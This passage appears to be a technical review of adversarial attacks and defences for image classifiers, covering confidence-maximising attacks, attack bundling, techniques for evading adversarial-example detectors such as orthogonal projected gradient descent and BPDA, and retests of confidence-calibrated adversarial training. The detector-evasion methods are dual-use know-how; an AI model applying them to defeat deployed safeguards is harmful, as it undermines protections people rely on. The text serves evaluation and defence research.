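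The guarantee also assumes that the defence rejects inputs by confidence alone, since a separate detector could flag the most confident error and miss a less confident one. The proof shows that the attacker is maximising the right quantity, but the result still depends on how well he searches. No practical optimiser is known to always find the maximum on a neural network, because the objective has many separate peaks.

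### PGD-Conf, step by step

Stutz and colleagues maximise the same quantity in a single run, with an attack they call PGD-Conf:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon}\; \max_{k \ne y}\; p_k(x+\delta)$$

The leading wrong class can change during the run. This saves the cost of a separate run for each class, though a run can settle on a class that is not the best one available. The attack works as follows:

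1. Start from the unchanged image (δ = 0) or from a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the largest wrong-class probability with respect to the pixels.
3. Add momentum, which is a weighted memory of earlier gradients, so that one unusual gradient does not throw the search off course.
4. Take a step, then project the result back into the ball and the valid pixel range.
5. Keep the new point only if the objective has improved. Otherwise return to the old point and reduce the step size. This is backtracking.
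6. After a fixed number of iterations, return the best point found.

Without backtracking, an attack whose steps are too long can jump back and forth over a narrow peak in its objective. On five SVHN images, 40 iterations with momentum and backtracking reached higher objective values than 40 iterations without them, and the oscillation disappeared.

The unchanged image is an effective starting point against CCAT, probably because CCAT's predictions are near-uniform at the edge of the L-infinity ball, so the output there is almost flat and its gradient gives little direction. A point drawn uniformly from the ball nearly always lies near that edge, because at least one of the 3,072 values in a small colour image is practically certain to have moved by more than 99% of ε. The unchanged image lies at the centre, where the confidence still varies.

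Stutz and colleagues combined PGD-Conf with other attacks. In the L-infinity tests they used these:

| Attack | Access to the network | Objective | Iterations | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-CE | Gradients | Lowest probability of the correct class | 200 | 50 |
| PGD-Conf | Gradients | Highest probability of a wrong class | 1,000 | 11 |
| Query Limited | Outputs only | Highest probability of a wrong class | 1,000 | 11 |
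| Simple | Outputs only | Highest probability of a wrong class | 1,000 | 10 |
| Square | Outputs only | Highest probability of a wrong class | 5,000 | 1 |
| Geometry | Outputs only | Highest probability of a wrong class | 1,000 | 1 |

The evaluation also included 5,000 random points per image. Pooling the runs raised the measured error on SVHN far more for CCAT than for an adversarially trained network. The five best runs against the adversarially trained network differed by less than one percentage point. Against CCAT, the best run was PGD-Conf started from the unchanged image, and the next four had little more than half its error rate. CCAT's pooled error was still much higher than the error from its best run, so different runs must have fooled different images.

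### Choosing the best attack for each image

*New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018) calls this pooling "attack bundling" and explains why it is wrong to compute an error rate for each attack separately and report the highest, as many papers do. Suppose there are two test images and two attacks, each of which fools a different image. The error rate is 50% under each attack, so a paper would report 50%, but an attacker who tries both attacks on each image always succeeds. With n images and n attacks that each fool one different image, the reported rate is 1/n and the true rate is 100%.

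An attacker with limited computing time should spend it on images whose wrong answers have not yet reached confidence τ. If τ is at least one half, knowing its value helps only in choosing which images in a batch need more work, not in attacking any single image.

Goodfellow tried the method on an MNIST classifier with an L-infinity budget of 0.3. PGD with 1,000 steps was stronger than PGD with 40 steps. Bundling both with uniform noise was slightly stronger still, and adding several random starts made the attack stronger again. The gain from bundling was small compared with the gain against CCAT, so one well-chosen attack may be nearly enough for some networks.

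Bundling assumes that the attacker can try many inputs before committing to one. A service might ban an account that tries too many, although an attacker with a copy of the model can run the trials on that instead. If the classifier's output varies randomly between calls, the best input in one trial may fail in the next, so the attacker has to compare averages over repeated calls. An attacker who sees the starting image only at the last moment may not have time for these trials.

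### Getting past a separate detector

Some defences leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector that flags suspicious inputs. The attacker then needs an input that the classifier mislabels and the detector doesn't flag. Carlini and Wagner tested ten such detectors from seven papers. Three used a second neural network to separate natural images from adversarial ones. Three used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to look for unusual statistics. Two used other statistical tests, and two checked inputs with randomisation or blurring.

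Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten detectors of adversarial examples, each with up to three levels of attacker knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that the detector exists. A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the detector was trained but has to train a copy on other data. A perfect-knowledge attacker has all the detector's parameters. Six of the ten detectors were much less effective against zero-knowledge attackers than their designers had believed. Against perfect-knowledge attackers, five gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

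Two detectors of adversarial images worked much better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. Grosse and colleagues added an eleventh class, "adversarial", to a ten-class network and trained it on attacked images. Gong and colleagues kept the classifier and trained a separate yes-or-no network. On MNIST, the two detectors caught 98.5% and 98% of the examples from the Carlini-Wagner attack when the attacker did not try to evade them. On CIFAR-10, for which neither group had claimed robustness, catching 70% of the attacks meant also rejecting 40% of the clean images.

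For an attacker with perfect knowledge, the network with the extra class is just another classifier, and the usual attack works on it directly. Against Gong's detector, Carlini and Wagner merged the two networks into a single function with N + 1 classes:

$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & \text{if } i \le N \\ \left(Z_D(x)+1\right)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j & \text{if } i = N+1 \end{cases}$$

Here $Z_F$ are the classifier's logits, and $Z_D$ is the detector's score, which is positive when it flags the input. Suppose the largest logit is 8. A detector score of 0.5 gives the extra class a logit of 12, so G outputs "adversarial". A score of −0.25 gives it a logit of 6, so G outputs the ordinary label. The construction needs the largest logit to be positive. An attack that makes G output an ordinary target class both fools the classifier and avoids the flag.

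The attacks on Grosse's and Gong's detectors both succeeded on every MNIST image. The average L2 size of the change to an image was 2.05 without a defence, 2.26 against Grosse's detector and 2.31 against Gong's, an increase of only 10% to 13%. On CIFAR-10 the increase was below 5%.

An attacker can sometimes beat a detector without knowing it is there, by making the classifier confident in a wrong answer. Stutz and colleagues tested two detectors from 2018 against attacks that took no account of a detector. One detector estimates local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a measure of how an input's neighbours are spread around it inside the network. The other uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the network's internal activations lie from those typical of a class. At the 1% operating point, the robust error under L-infinity attacks was 91.0% for LID and 73.0% for Mahalanobis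 on SVHN, and 99.0% and 94.1% on CIFAR-10. Both detectors did far better on random images tuned for high confidence, accepting at most 8.6% of them. Unlike the attacked images, these did not resemble photographs.

### Tests that were adaptive but too weak

By 2020 the designers of nearly all new defences tested them with adaptive attacks, up from almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen recent defences from the main machine learning conferences and got past all of them. They lowered the accuracy of most to that of a baseline model with no defence. Their attacks used only known tools and were simpler than the designers' own.

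At least four of the thirteen were detectors. *The Odds are Odd* and *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* test images, another method checks audio for temporal consistency, and *Asymmetrical Adversarial Training* trains detectors on adversarial examples. In all four cases, the loss function was part of the problem. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. A weighted sum of "wrong label" and "low detector score" is not consistent. It can reach its maximum at an input that the classifier gets badly wrong but the detector flags, or at one that looks natural but still has its correct label. In either case, even a perfect optimiser would return a failed attack.

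The attacker can get around this by replacing the two goals with one. In a feature adversary, he picks a natural image x* from another class and changes his own image, within the ball, until the activations at some inner layer match those of x*. The later layers compute their results only from those activations, so a closer match brings the label and confidence closer to those of x*, along with the score of any detector that reads only those later layers. A detector that reads earlier layers could still detect a difference.

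The detector from *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* is still a baseline for newer detectors. In *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025), it had an AUC of 0.96 against the Square attack on CIFAR-10 but only 0.54 against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Neither attack targets the detector.

### When the two goals conflict

The usual joint attack minimises the sum

$$-L_{\text{cls}}(x+\delta, y) + \lambda\, D(x+\delta)$$

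where $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the classification loss, D is the detector's score and λ sets the balance. If λ is too small, the detector flags the result. If it is too large, the label stays correct. The gradients of the two terms can also point in opposite directions, so that a step towards a wrong label makes the input look more suspicious.

Yun and colleagues measured this conflict for their own detector, RLT, which has two parts. One part uses small networks trained on clean images to reconstruct the classifier's earlier activations from its last ones, and gives a high score when the reconstruction error is large and concentrated in a few layers. The other applies learned transformations to the image and checks whether the output changes unusually much compared with the internal features. On 1,000 successful PGD examples, the median cosine between the direction that favours a wrong label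 and the direction that lowers the reconstruction score was −0.762, where −1 would mean exactly opposite. The cosine was negative for 99.8% of the examples. They interpret this as a strong local trade-off, but they measured only points that PGD had already reached, and another point in the ball may both produce a wrong label and keep the reconstruction score low.

Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues proposed orthogonal projected gradient descent in 2021 for this situation. Let $g_f$ be the direction that favours a wrong label fastest, and $g_d$ the direction that lowers the detector's score fastest. The attacker removes from $g_f$ the part that lies along $g_d$:

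$$g_f^{\perp} = g_f - \frac{g_f \cdot g_d}{\lVert g_d \rVert^2}\, g_d$$

A small step along $g_f^{\perp}$ moves the input towards a wrong label and, to a first approximation, leaves the detector's score unchanged. Once the label is wrong, the attacker swaps the roles of the classifier and the detector, lowering the detector's score while keeping the wrong label.

With two gradients of equal length and a cosine of −0.762, a step along their sum achieves about 35% of the best possible progress on each goal. A step orthogonal to the detector's gradient achieves 65% on the label without reducing progress on the detector. These figures hold for L2 steps and only approximately for the sign steps of an L-infinity attack. Neither method guarantees that the search ends at a good point.

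Yun and colleagues found that the orthogonal attack was very effective against older detectors. The table gives missed-attack rates for six detectors on CIFAR-10, counted over correctly labelled images. The 5% and 50% are the shares of clean images that each detector wrongly flags.

| Detector | ε = 0.01, 5% flagged | ε = 0.01, 50% flagged | ε = 8/255, 5% flagged | ε = 8/255, 50% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
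| RLT (2025) | 24.6% | 0.4% | 66.3% | 19.2% |
| BEYOND (2024) | 11.6% | 1.2% | 86.2% | 51.8% |
| DLA (2020) | 37.4% | 16.3% | 100% | 71.8% |
| SPAM (2019) | 98.8% | 54.0% | 100% | 62.0% |
| SID (2021) | 93.1% | 76.6% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Trapdoor (2020) | 100% | 93.0% | 100% | 92.0% |

At ε = 8/255, with the detectors set to reject 5% of clean images, four of the six stopped no attacks. RLT did best, but it still let through two-thirds of them.

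### How designers test the newest detectors

The plain weighted sum was a stronger attack on RLT than the orthogonal attack. At ε = 8/255, with 5% of clean images flagged, it raised the missed-attack rate to between 76.6% and 79.3%, depending on λ. Yun and colleagues tried λ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the largest value gave the strongest attack at every threshold they tested. The difference between λ values was within the noise at 5% flagged but clear at 25%, where the missed-attack rate went from 45.7% to 55.5%. A larger λ might therefore do more damage. The results are averaged separately for each λ, and an attacker who chose the best λ for each image, as in bundling, would do at least as well.

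Against the same detector, attacks that ignored it gave AUCs from 0.96 to above 0.99 on CIFAR-10. The paper acknowledges that the joint attack severely degrades RLT when RLT is used alone, and lists better optimisation, more restarts and query attacks as future work.

RLT did much better with an adversarially trained classifier, reaching a missed-attack rate of 6.4% to 6.7% at a 5% flag rate. The missed-attack rate excludes clean errors, which adversarial training usually increases. BEYOND, a detector based on a quite different idea, reached a similar 6.8% with an adversarially trained classifier, but at a 25% flag rate. Rates this low need independent checking because Tramèr's 2022 proof implies that a very good detector could be turned into a very good, though extremely slow, robust classifier.

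A detector that reads a network's internal features stops working when the network is replaced. To address this problem, *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) condenses the features of several layers into a small graph and learns which relationships between the layers are typical of adversarial inputs. For a new network, it keeps this graph module fixed and trains only the part that translates the new network's features.

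The tests covered CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, another set of small photographs, with three changes of network, five amounts of training data and four attacks that target the classifier and the detector together. Overall, GraphRectify had a higher AUC than a detector trained from scratch on the new network, although training from scratch remained competitive with the least training data. These results are good evidence that detectors can be reused, but weaker evidence of security, because they rely on AUC and because averaging over attacks doesn't account for an attacker who picks the best attack for each image.

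Like the designers of the detectors broken in 2020, the designers of RLT and GraphRectify ran these tests themselves. Their attacks are much better than those of 2017, but the field's history is good reason to treat a designer's own missed-attack rate as a lower bound on the true rate.

### Telling robustness from a failed search

A failed attack may mean that the ball contains no confident error, or only that the search did not find one. Searches often fail because of gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient useless but leaves adversarial examples that an attacker can find by searching another way. Tramèr and colleagues describe a defence that deliberately masks gradients by replacing the network's ReLU units with a function that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input changes which values are kept, so the output changes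 abruptly and its gradient is a poor guide for the attack.

If one component of a defence has no usable gradient, attackers can run it normally in the forward pass and replace it with a smooth approximation when they compute gradients. The attack on RLT uses this standard technique, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), to compute gradients through the step where the detector converts its raw scores to ranks among clean images. If a defence is random, attackers typically average the gradient over many random draws. They can also use an attack that needs no gradients.

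Several checks help a tester decide whether an attack is strong enough:

- The number of fooled images must not fall when ε grows, because the larger ball contains the smaller one. With no limit on ε, the attacker can replace the image with a clean photograph of another class, which the threshold nearly always accepts, so almost every attack should succeed. If success levels off far below that, the search is failing.
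- More iterations and more starts should eventually stop making a difference. For Stutz and colleagues, 200 iterations were enough against adversarially trained networks, but CCAT needed up to 1,000.
- An attack that sees only outputs should not find errors that a gradient attack misses. If it does, the gradients are probably misleading.
- The highest values of the attacker's objective should belong to wrong answers that the defence accepts. If they belong to rejected inputs, the objective is the problem, and more computing time will not help.

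A gradient-free attack used as a check has to target the whole system, including the detector. Yun and colleagues ran SimBA, an attack that makes small random changes and keeps those that help, with 1,000 queries per image. It fooled the undefended classifier on 94.5% of the images, and the missed-attack rate was 2.4% with RLT at a 5% flag rate. But the attack used only the classifier's outputs, so the result shows that RLT catches an attack that ignores the detector's score. It doesn't show whether the gradients of that score are reliable.

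A tester can also check an attack by modifying the defended classifier so that each perturbation ball contains a known input with a wrong label and a confidence above τ, then running the same attack again. If the attack misses these planted errors, its failure against the original defence is not evidence of robustness.

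## Confidence-calibrated adversarial training

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) trains a network to make low-confidence predictions on inputs an attacker has changed, so that a confidence threshold can reject those inputs. It is hard to evaluate because it also makes successful attacks harder to find.

### What ordinary adversarial training leaves open

Stutz and colleagues start from the fact that the adversarial training loss rewards confident, correct predictions throughout the epsilon-ball but does not cover points outside it. Because the network learns to be confident inside the ball, it tends to stay confident outside. In a direction that leads towards another class, the prediction has to change somewhere from a confident "cat" to a confident "dog", and in their plots this often happens just past the edge of the ball.

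Their adversarially trained networks had much higher robust error when attacks exceeded the training budget. On MNIST, networks trained at an L-infinity budget of 0.3 had a robust error of 1.7% at that budget and 100% at 0.4. A person could still read the digits attacked at 0.4, because that budget leaves the white strokes lighter than the black background. On SVHN, the error rose from 56.0% at the training budget of 0.03 to 88.4% at 0.06.

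CCAT instead trains the network to give an output that it can safely extend beyond the ball. Stutz and colleagues hypothesize that a network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 at the edge of the ball will keep doing so until the input comes near real examples of another class, because this output conflicts with nothing just outside the ball. They support the hypothesis with plots of the confidence along straight lines between two MNIST digits, a 2 and a 7. CCAT's output soon became uniform between the two digits, while the adversarially trained network was confident along the whole line, even on blends that resemble neither digit.

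### The training step

CCAT changes adversarial training in two places, the attack and the target. One step goes as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of labelled images (100 in the experiments) and split it in half.
2. For each image in one half, run PGD-Conf for 40 iterations to find a perturbation δ.
3. Add δ to the image.
4. Compute a weight λ from the size of δ: $\lambda(\delta) = \left(1 - \min(1, \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty/\epsilon)\right)^{\rho}$
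5. Build a target that mixes the correct label with the uniform distribution over the K classes: $\tilde{y} = \lambda(\delta)\,\text{onehot}(y) + (1-\lambda(\delta))\,\tfrac{1}{K}$
6. Update the parameters to lower the total cross-entropy, using the mixed targets for the attacked half and the ordinary labels for the clean half.

Here onehot(y) is the vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The cross-entropy against a mixed target is $-\sum_k \tilde{y}_k \log p_k$, which is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the target. The clean half trains the network to predict the correct labels, since the targets for the attacked half are mostly close to uniform.

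Stutz and colleagues call the formula for λ a power transition, and the exponent ρ sets how steep it is. They used ρ = 10. For ten classes and ε = 0.03, the targets are:

| Largest change to any value | λ | Target for the correct class | Target for each wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.712 | 0.741 | 0.029 |
| 0.003 | 0.349 | 0.414 | 0.065 |
| 0.006 | 0.107 | 0.197 | 0.089 |
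| 0.015 | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.100 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At a tenth of the budget, λ is 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349, and the correct class also gets a tenth of the remaining 0.651, so its target is 0.414. At half the budget, the target distribution is almost uniform. The correct class's target falls below the SVHN threshold of about 0.6 at a change of about 0.0017, less than half a step on the 0–255 scale. A network that fitted its targets perfectly would therefore reject an attacked image changed by a single grey level.

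The method resembles label smoothing, which mixes a fixed share of the uniform distribution into every target. In CCAT, the share grows with the size of the perturbation and reaches 100% at the edge of the ball.

"Calibrated" usually means that a classifier's predictions with confidence 0.8 are right 80% of the time. CCAT's targets are not calibrated in this sense. A photograph of a cat whose pixels have each changed by 0.015 still shows a cat, so the true probability of "cat" is close to 1, and under Chow's rule the classifier should answer. CCAT instead trains the network to give "cat" a probability of 0.1, so that it rejects such images when it cannot be trusted to label them correctly.

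The protection therefore depends completely on the threshold. When Stutz and colleagues set the threshold to zero and attacked with PGD-Conf, the robust error of CCAT was 91.0% on SVHN and 95.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 56.9% and 61.3% for ordinary adversarial training. Nearly every attack on CCAT changes the label, so the defence works only if the model gives the wrong label low confidence.

Changing the training attack but not the target has little effect on thresholded error. A network trained with PGD-Conf and ordinary targets had a thresholded error of 52.5% on SVHN and 61.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 54.9% and 60.9% for a network trained with the usual PGD. The mixed target accounts for the rest of CCAT's behaviour.

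### A problem with two points

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, and Stutz and colleagues use a small example to prove that CCAT can avoid this reduction. The input x is 0 with probability p₀ and ε otherwise. The correct class is always 2 at x = 0 and always 1 at x = ε. The attacker may change x by up to ε, so it can turn either input into the other.

With p₀ = 0.3, adversarial training counts the larger of the losses at the two positions for each point, and the total is lowest when the network gives the same output at both. The best common output is a probability of 0.7 for class 1, the share of class 1 in the data. The network then misclassifies x = 0, so its clean error is 30%. Training on half clean and half attacked examples leads to the same solution.

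With CCAT, an attack on the point at ε moves it to 0, and its target there is no longer "class 1" but a mixture that gives class 2 a share of (1 − λ)/2, where λ now stands for λ(ε). At x = 0 the network thus meets clean examples of class 2 with weight p₀ and attacked copies of the other point with weight 1 − p₀. The cross-entropy is lowest at the weighted average:

$$p(\text{class } 2 \mid x=0) = p_0 + (1-p_0)\,\frac{1-\lambda}{2}$$

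At x = 0, the probability of the correct class, class 2, is above one half exactly when λ(ε) < p₀/(1 − p₀), which is 0.43 for p₀ = 0.3. At x = ε, the condition is λ(ε) < (1 − p₀)/p₀, or 2.33, which always holds. If λ(ε) were 0.5, the probability of class 2 at x = 0 would be 0.475, and the network would misclassify that point. The power transition has λ(ε) = 0, which gives the correct class a probability of 0.65 at x = 0 and 0.85 at x = ε, so the clean error is zero.

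Stutz and colleagues take the example to show that CCAT improves accuracy "while preserving robustness", but the proposition covers only clean accuracy, and the classifier in this example is not robust. A threshold that accepts the clean points can be at most 0.65. An attacker can then move x = 0 to ε, where the classifier predicts class 1 with confidence 0.85, or move x = ε to 0, where it predicts class 2 with confidence 0.65. The classifier accepts both wrong predictions, so its thresholded robust error is 100%.

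No classifier can protect both points. Protecting the point at ε requires the answer "class 1" at ε, but this answer is an accepted error for an input perturbed from 0 to ε. The lowest possible robust risk with detection is therefore 30%, which adversarial training achieves. In this example, CCAT gains clean accuracy but loses robustness.

The example also assumes that the network can represent any function, that the attack always finds the worst point, and that examples of different classes lie within ε of each other. On CIFAR-10, two photographs of different objects nearly always differ by far more than 0.03 in at least one of their 3,072 values, so overlapping ε-balls probably explain little of the accuracy that adversarial training loses there. Experiments are needed to determine whether CCAT recovers that accuracy on real images.

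### What Stutz and colleagues measured

They trained CCAT on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 using only L-infinity perturbations, of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on the other two. They then attacked it with larger L-infinity perturbations, perturbations in other norms, and two other attacks. In one, called an adversarial frame, the attacker can change only a border two or three pixels wide, but in any way. The other starts from random noise and adjusts it until the classifier is confident in some class.

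For each norm, the test pooled up to seven attacks. The table gives error rates in per cent, all at the 1% operating point except those in the "no threshold" row. "Half-and-half" is adversarial training on half clean and half attacked images, the closest match to CCAT's own batches. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises the network when a perturbation changes its output.

| Test | CIFAR-10: CCAT | CIFAR-10: half-and-half | CIFAR-10: TRADES | SVHN: CCAT | SVHN: half-and-half |
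|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, no threshold | 10.1 | 16.6 | 15.2 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Clean images | 6.7 | 15.5 | 13.2 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| L-infinity 0.03 (used in training) | 68.4 | 62.7 | 43.5 | 39.1 | 56.0 |
| L-infinity 0.06 | 92.4 | 93.7 | 81.0 | 53.1 | 88.4 |
| L2 size 2 | 52.2 | 98.4 | 70.9 | 29.0 | 99.4 |
| L1 size 24 | 58.8 | 98.4 | 96.9 | 31.7 | 99.5 |
| L0, 10 pixels | 23.0 | 74.4 | 36.9 | 3.5 | 73.6 |
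| Adversarial frames | 66.1 | 78.7 | 72.1 | 3.7 | 33.6 |
| Images grown from noise (share accepted) | 0.0 | 75.0 | 76.2 | 0.0 | 86.3 |

On CIFAR-10, CCAT was somewhat worse than half-and-half training against the attack that both had trained on, and much worse than TRADES. It did better on clean accuracy and against attacks that neither had trained on. With the threshold, its clean error was 6.7%, compared with 7.4% for a network with standard training. On SVHN, CCAT did better in every comparison. On MNIST, its error at the training budget was 7.4%, compared with 1.7% for half-and-half training, but at a budget of 0.4 its error was 11.9%, compared with 100%.

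Stutz and colleagues give CCAT's error under the trained attack on CIFAR-10 as 67.9% in their discussion but 68.4% in their main table. The lower figure appears in a supplementary table for a threshold that rejects 2% of clean images, so 68.4% is the figure to use for a threshold that rejects 1%.

The comparison with TRADES is also uneven because the pre-trained TRADES network has about 46.1 million weights, while CCAT and the half-and-half network are both ResNet-20 models with about 4.3 million. Larger networks generally gain more from adversarial training, so network size may explain part of the 25-point gap.

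A real attacker would not be limited to one norm. When Stutz and colleagues let the attacker choose the best unseen attack for each image, CCAT's error was 23.9% on MNIST and 61.1% on SVHN, where both adversarially trained networks failed on almost every image. On CIFAR-10, CCAT's error was 94.8%, about the same as the other networks'. Without the L-infinity attack of size 0.06, it fell to 77.6%, compared with 97.3% for TRADES.

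On a version of CIFAR-10 with ordinary image damage such as blur, fog and noise, CCAT's mean error was 8.5%, compared with 12.3% for standard training. CCAT's mean is misleadingly low because it rejected every image with certain kinds of noise, and the evaluation records 0% error for any kind of damage on which a classifier gives no answers.

### Was the search finished?

On SVHN, the best single run gave an error of 23.6%, and all 84 runs together gave 39.1%. Stutz and colleagues conclude from this gap that CCAT is more difficult to "crack" than adversarial training. However, a difficult search does not protect against an attacker with enough time, so robustness should be measured by the error that a perfect search would find.

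Their ablation table, which gives the thresholded error on SVHN for single runs of PGD-Conf with various settings, shows how easily a weak search could have gone unnoticed.

| Attack settings | Adversarial training | CCAT |
|---|---|---|
| 40 iterations from the unchanged image | 38.4% | 4.0% |
| 200 iterations from the unchanged image | 46.2% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 iterations from the unchanged image | 49.9% | 22.8% |
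| 2,000 iterations from the unchanged image | 50.1% | 23.3% |
| 2,000 iterations from a random point | 51.8% | 5.2% |
| 300 iterations, no backtracking | 38.1% | 2.6% |
| 300 iterations, no backtracking or momentum | 30.8% | 2.6% |

A tester who ran 200 iterations would have reported a 5% error for CCAT. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 iterations added only half a percentage point, normally a sign of convergence, but new starting points added another 15 points. A run that had stopped improving had therefore reached only one of several local maxima.

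Adding different kinds of attack also seemed to confirm the result. In the ablation of ρ, the eleven runs of PGD-Conf alone reached an error of 38.5%, so the other 73 runs, including several that use no gradients, added only about half a point. By the usual checks, 39.1% looks close to the true figure.

The L2 results understate CCAT's vulnerability. An L-infinity change of 0.03 has an L2 size of at most 1.66 on these images, and the L2 tests allowed a size of 2, so they allowed every perturbation from the L-infinity tests. The strongest L2 attack should therefore succeed at least as often as the strongest L-infinity attack. But on CIFAR-10, CCAT's missed-attack rate was 59.9% under the L-infinity attacks and 43.7% under the L2 attacks. On SVHN, the rates were 35.5% and 25.4%. The L2 attacks therefore missed errors that the L-infinity attacks had found on at least 16% of the CIFAR-10 images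 and 10% of the SVHN images.

The true L2 error of CCAT on CIFAR-10 is therefore at least about 68%, not 52.2%. This is still well below the 98.4% of half-and-half training, but it nearly eliminates CCAT's lead over TRADES, whose L2 error was 70.9%. The adversarially trained networks in the same tests show no such inconsistency. The same calculation cannot be used to check the L1 and L0 results, because those balls do not contain the L-infinity ball, but it is a reason to be cautious about them.

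### Retests by other groups

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, trained CCAT networks by the original recipe and compared two attacks on them. One was PGD-Conf with backtracking, 1,000 iterations and ten random starts. The other was their own attack, which works much like MaxConfidence:

1. For each wrong class in turn, run PGD with momentum for 200 iterations to maximise the logarithm of that class's probability.
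2. Repeat from the unchanged image and from five random points.
3. Repeat everything with three step sizes, the largest of which is ten times the original attack's step on SVHN and CIFAR-10.
4. For each image, count the attack as successful if any of these runs produced an accepted wrong answer.

The logarithm rescales the gradient but does not change the sign of its entries, so it should make little difference to an attack that steps by the sign. The gain probably comes more from the separate runs for each class and from the larger steps, which can move the search across the flat regions that CCAT's uniform targets create. Backtracking instead shrinks the step, dividing it by 1.1 after each failed update, so after 24 failures the step is about a tenth of its original size and the search can get stuck.

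The table gives the share of images that survived, which is one minus Tramèr's robust risk with detection. The thresholds rejected 1% of correctly classified clean images on MNIST and 5% on the other two datasets. The last column shows results for adversarial training with a confidence threshold, tested against a pool of attacks that included the stronger one.

| Dataset and L-infinity budget | CCAT, backtracking attack | CCAT, stronger attack | Adversarial training |
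|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 88.5% | 83.2% | 91.6% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 85.3% | 75.5% | 0.0% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 64.1% | 45.3% | 46.1% |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 62.3% | 9.1% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.7% | 27.7% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 38.2% | 8.8% | 10.5% |

Chen and colleagues ran the backtracking attack without the other six attacks in the original pool, so the first two columns make the original evaluation look weaker than it was. The pooled errors that Stutz and colleagues published for a 5% clean rejection rate are a fairer comparison. The two groups count clean rejections differently, but the thresholded error is lower than the robust risk by at most the share of clean images that the classifier rejects.

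On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the risk was 72.3% and CCAT rejected about 9% of clean images, so its thresholded error was between about 63% and 72%. The retest therefore agrees with the 66.0% that Stutz and colleagues reported. On SVHN, the risk of 54.7% and a clean rejection rate of about 8% imply an error of at least 47%, compared with 36.5% in the original results. At double the budget on SVHN, the full pool of attacks left 5.5% of images safe, which implies an error of at least 87%. The original figure was 42.2%, at the slightly smaller budget of 0.06.

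Most of CCAT's apparent robustness to doubled perturbations on SVHN was thus due to the attacks failing to find errors that existed. Its lead over adversarial training at the training budget had the same cause, and the two methods were level in the retest. The attack pool had looked complete but missed a large group of errors, probably because none of its runs took large steps towards one chosen class at a time. On MNIST, however, CCAT still protected three-quarters of the images at a budget of 0.4, where the adversarially trained network protected none.

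In the retest, Chen and colleagues trained their own TRADES networks on CIFAR-10 with the same small ResNet-20 architecture. With a confidence threshold, TRADES kept 50.0% of the images safe at 8/255, compared with 27.7% for CCAT. The gap that Stutz and colleagues had found against the trained attack was therefore not due to network size.

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, compared CCAT with other methods on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 for each. They set the threshold to reject at most 5% of correctly classified inputs and measured accuracy on the remaining inputs. The first four columns use PGD with 100 steps and ten restarts, except on clean images. The last column uses a multi-target attack, which targets each wrong class in turn.

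| Training method | Clean | L-infinity 8/255 | L-infinity 16/255 | L2 size 0.5 | Multi-target, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAT | 92.4% | 51.7% | 45.1% | 67.1% | 34.2% |
| Adversarial training | 86.5% | 57.3% | 34.8% | 69.1% | not reported |
| TRADES | 86.1% | 57.6% | 37.6% | 67.9% | 53.7% |

None of these attacks is designed to get past the threshold. Ordinary PGD works poorly against CCAT. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, Stutz and colleagues found that it changed every label but left a thresholded error of only 0.2%. CCAT's lead at 16/255 in the table comes from tests with this attack, and it disappeared in later tests by Chen and colleagues. The multi-target attack, which comes closer to searching for a confident error, lowered CCAT's accuracy by 17 points and TRADES's by only 4.

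The accuracies are also hard to compare with robust errors, because they leave refused images out of the count.

Pang and colleagues did confirm CCAT's advantage on common image corruptions. Across ten types, including blur, snow, fog and compression, its accuracy on accepted inputs averaged 84%, about ten points above that of TRADES. This is better evidence than the original mean because the ten types exclude the noise that CCAT rejects entirely.

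One criticism of CCAT is that training calibrates the probability of the true class, while the threshold at test time acts on the largest probability, whichever class it belongs to. The two can differ when the network is wrong. The criticism is fair for inputs that training never reached, but it overstates the problem at the points that the training attack finds. The mixed target sets all ten probabilities, and with a uniform target the cross-entropy is 4.1 for a network that puts 0.9 on one wrong class, against 2.3 for the uniform output. Training therefore penalises confident errors, but only where its own attack, which uses 40 small steps with backtracking, finds them.

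### Refusing images that have barely changed

The retests by Chen and colleagues also measured how easily an attacker can cause a rejection. They counted a rejection as a failure if the perturbation was at most 5% of the budget. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, this is a change of 0.4 on the 0–255 scale, less than one grey level. Adversarial training with a threshold failed on 53.9% of SVHN images and 50.1% of CIFAR-10 images, almost the same as when rejecting a perturbed image never counted as a failure. CCAT failed on every image in both datasets. On MNIST, it rejected only 1.8% of the clean test digits, but for 99.3% of the digits it rejected at least one version within a change of 0.02.

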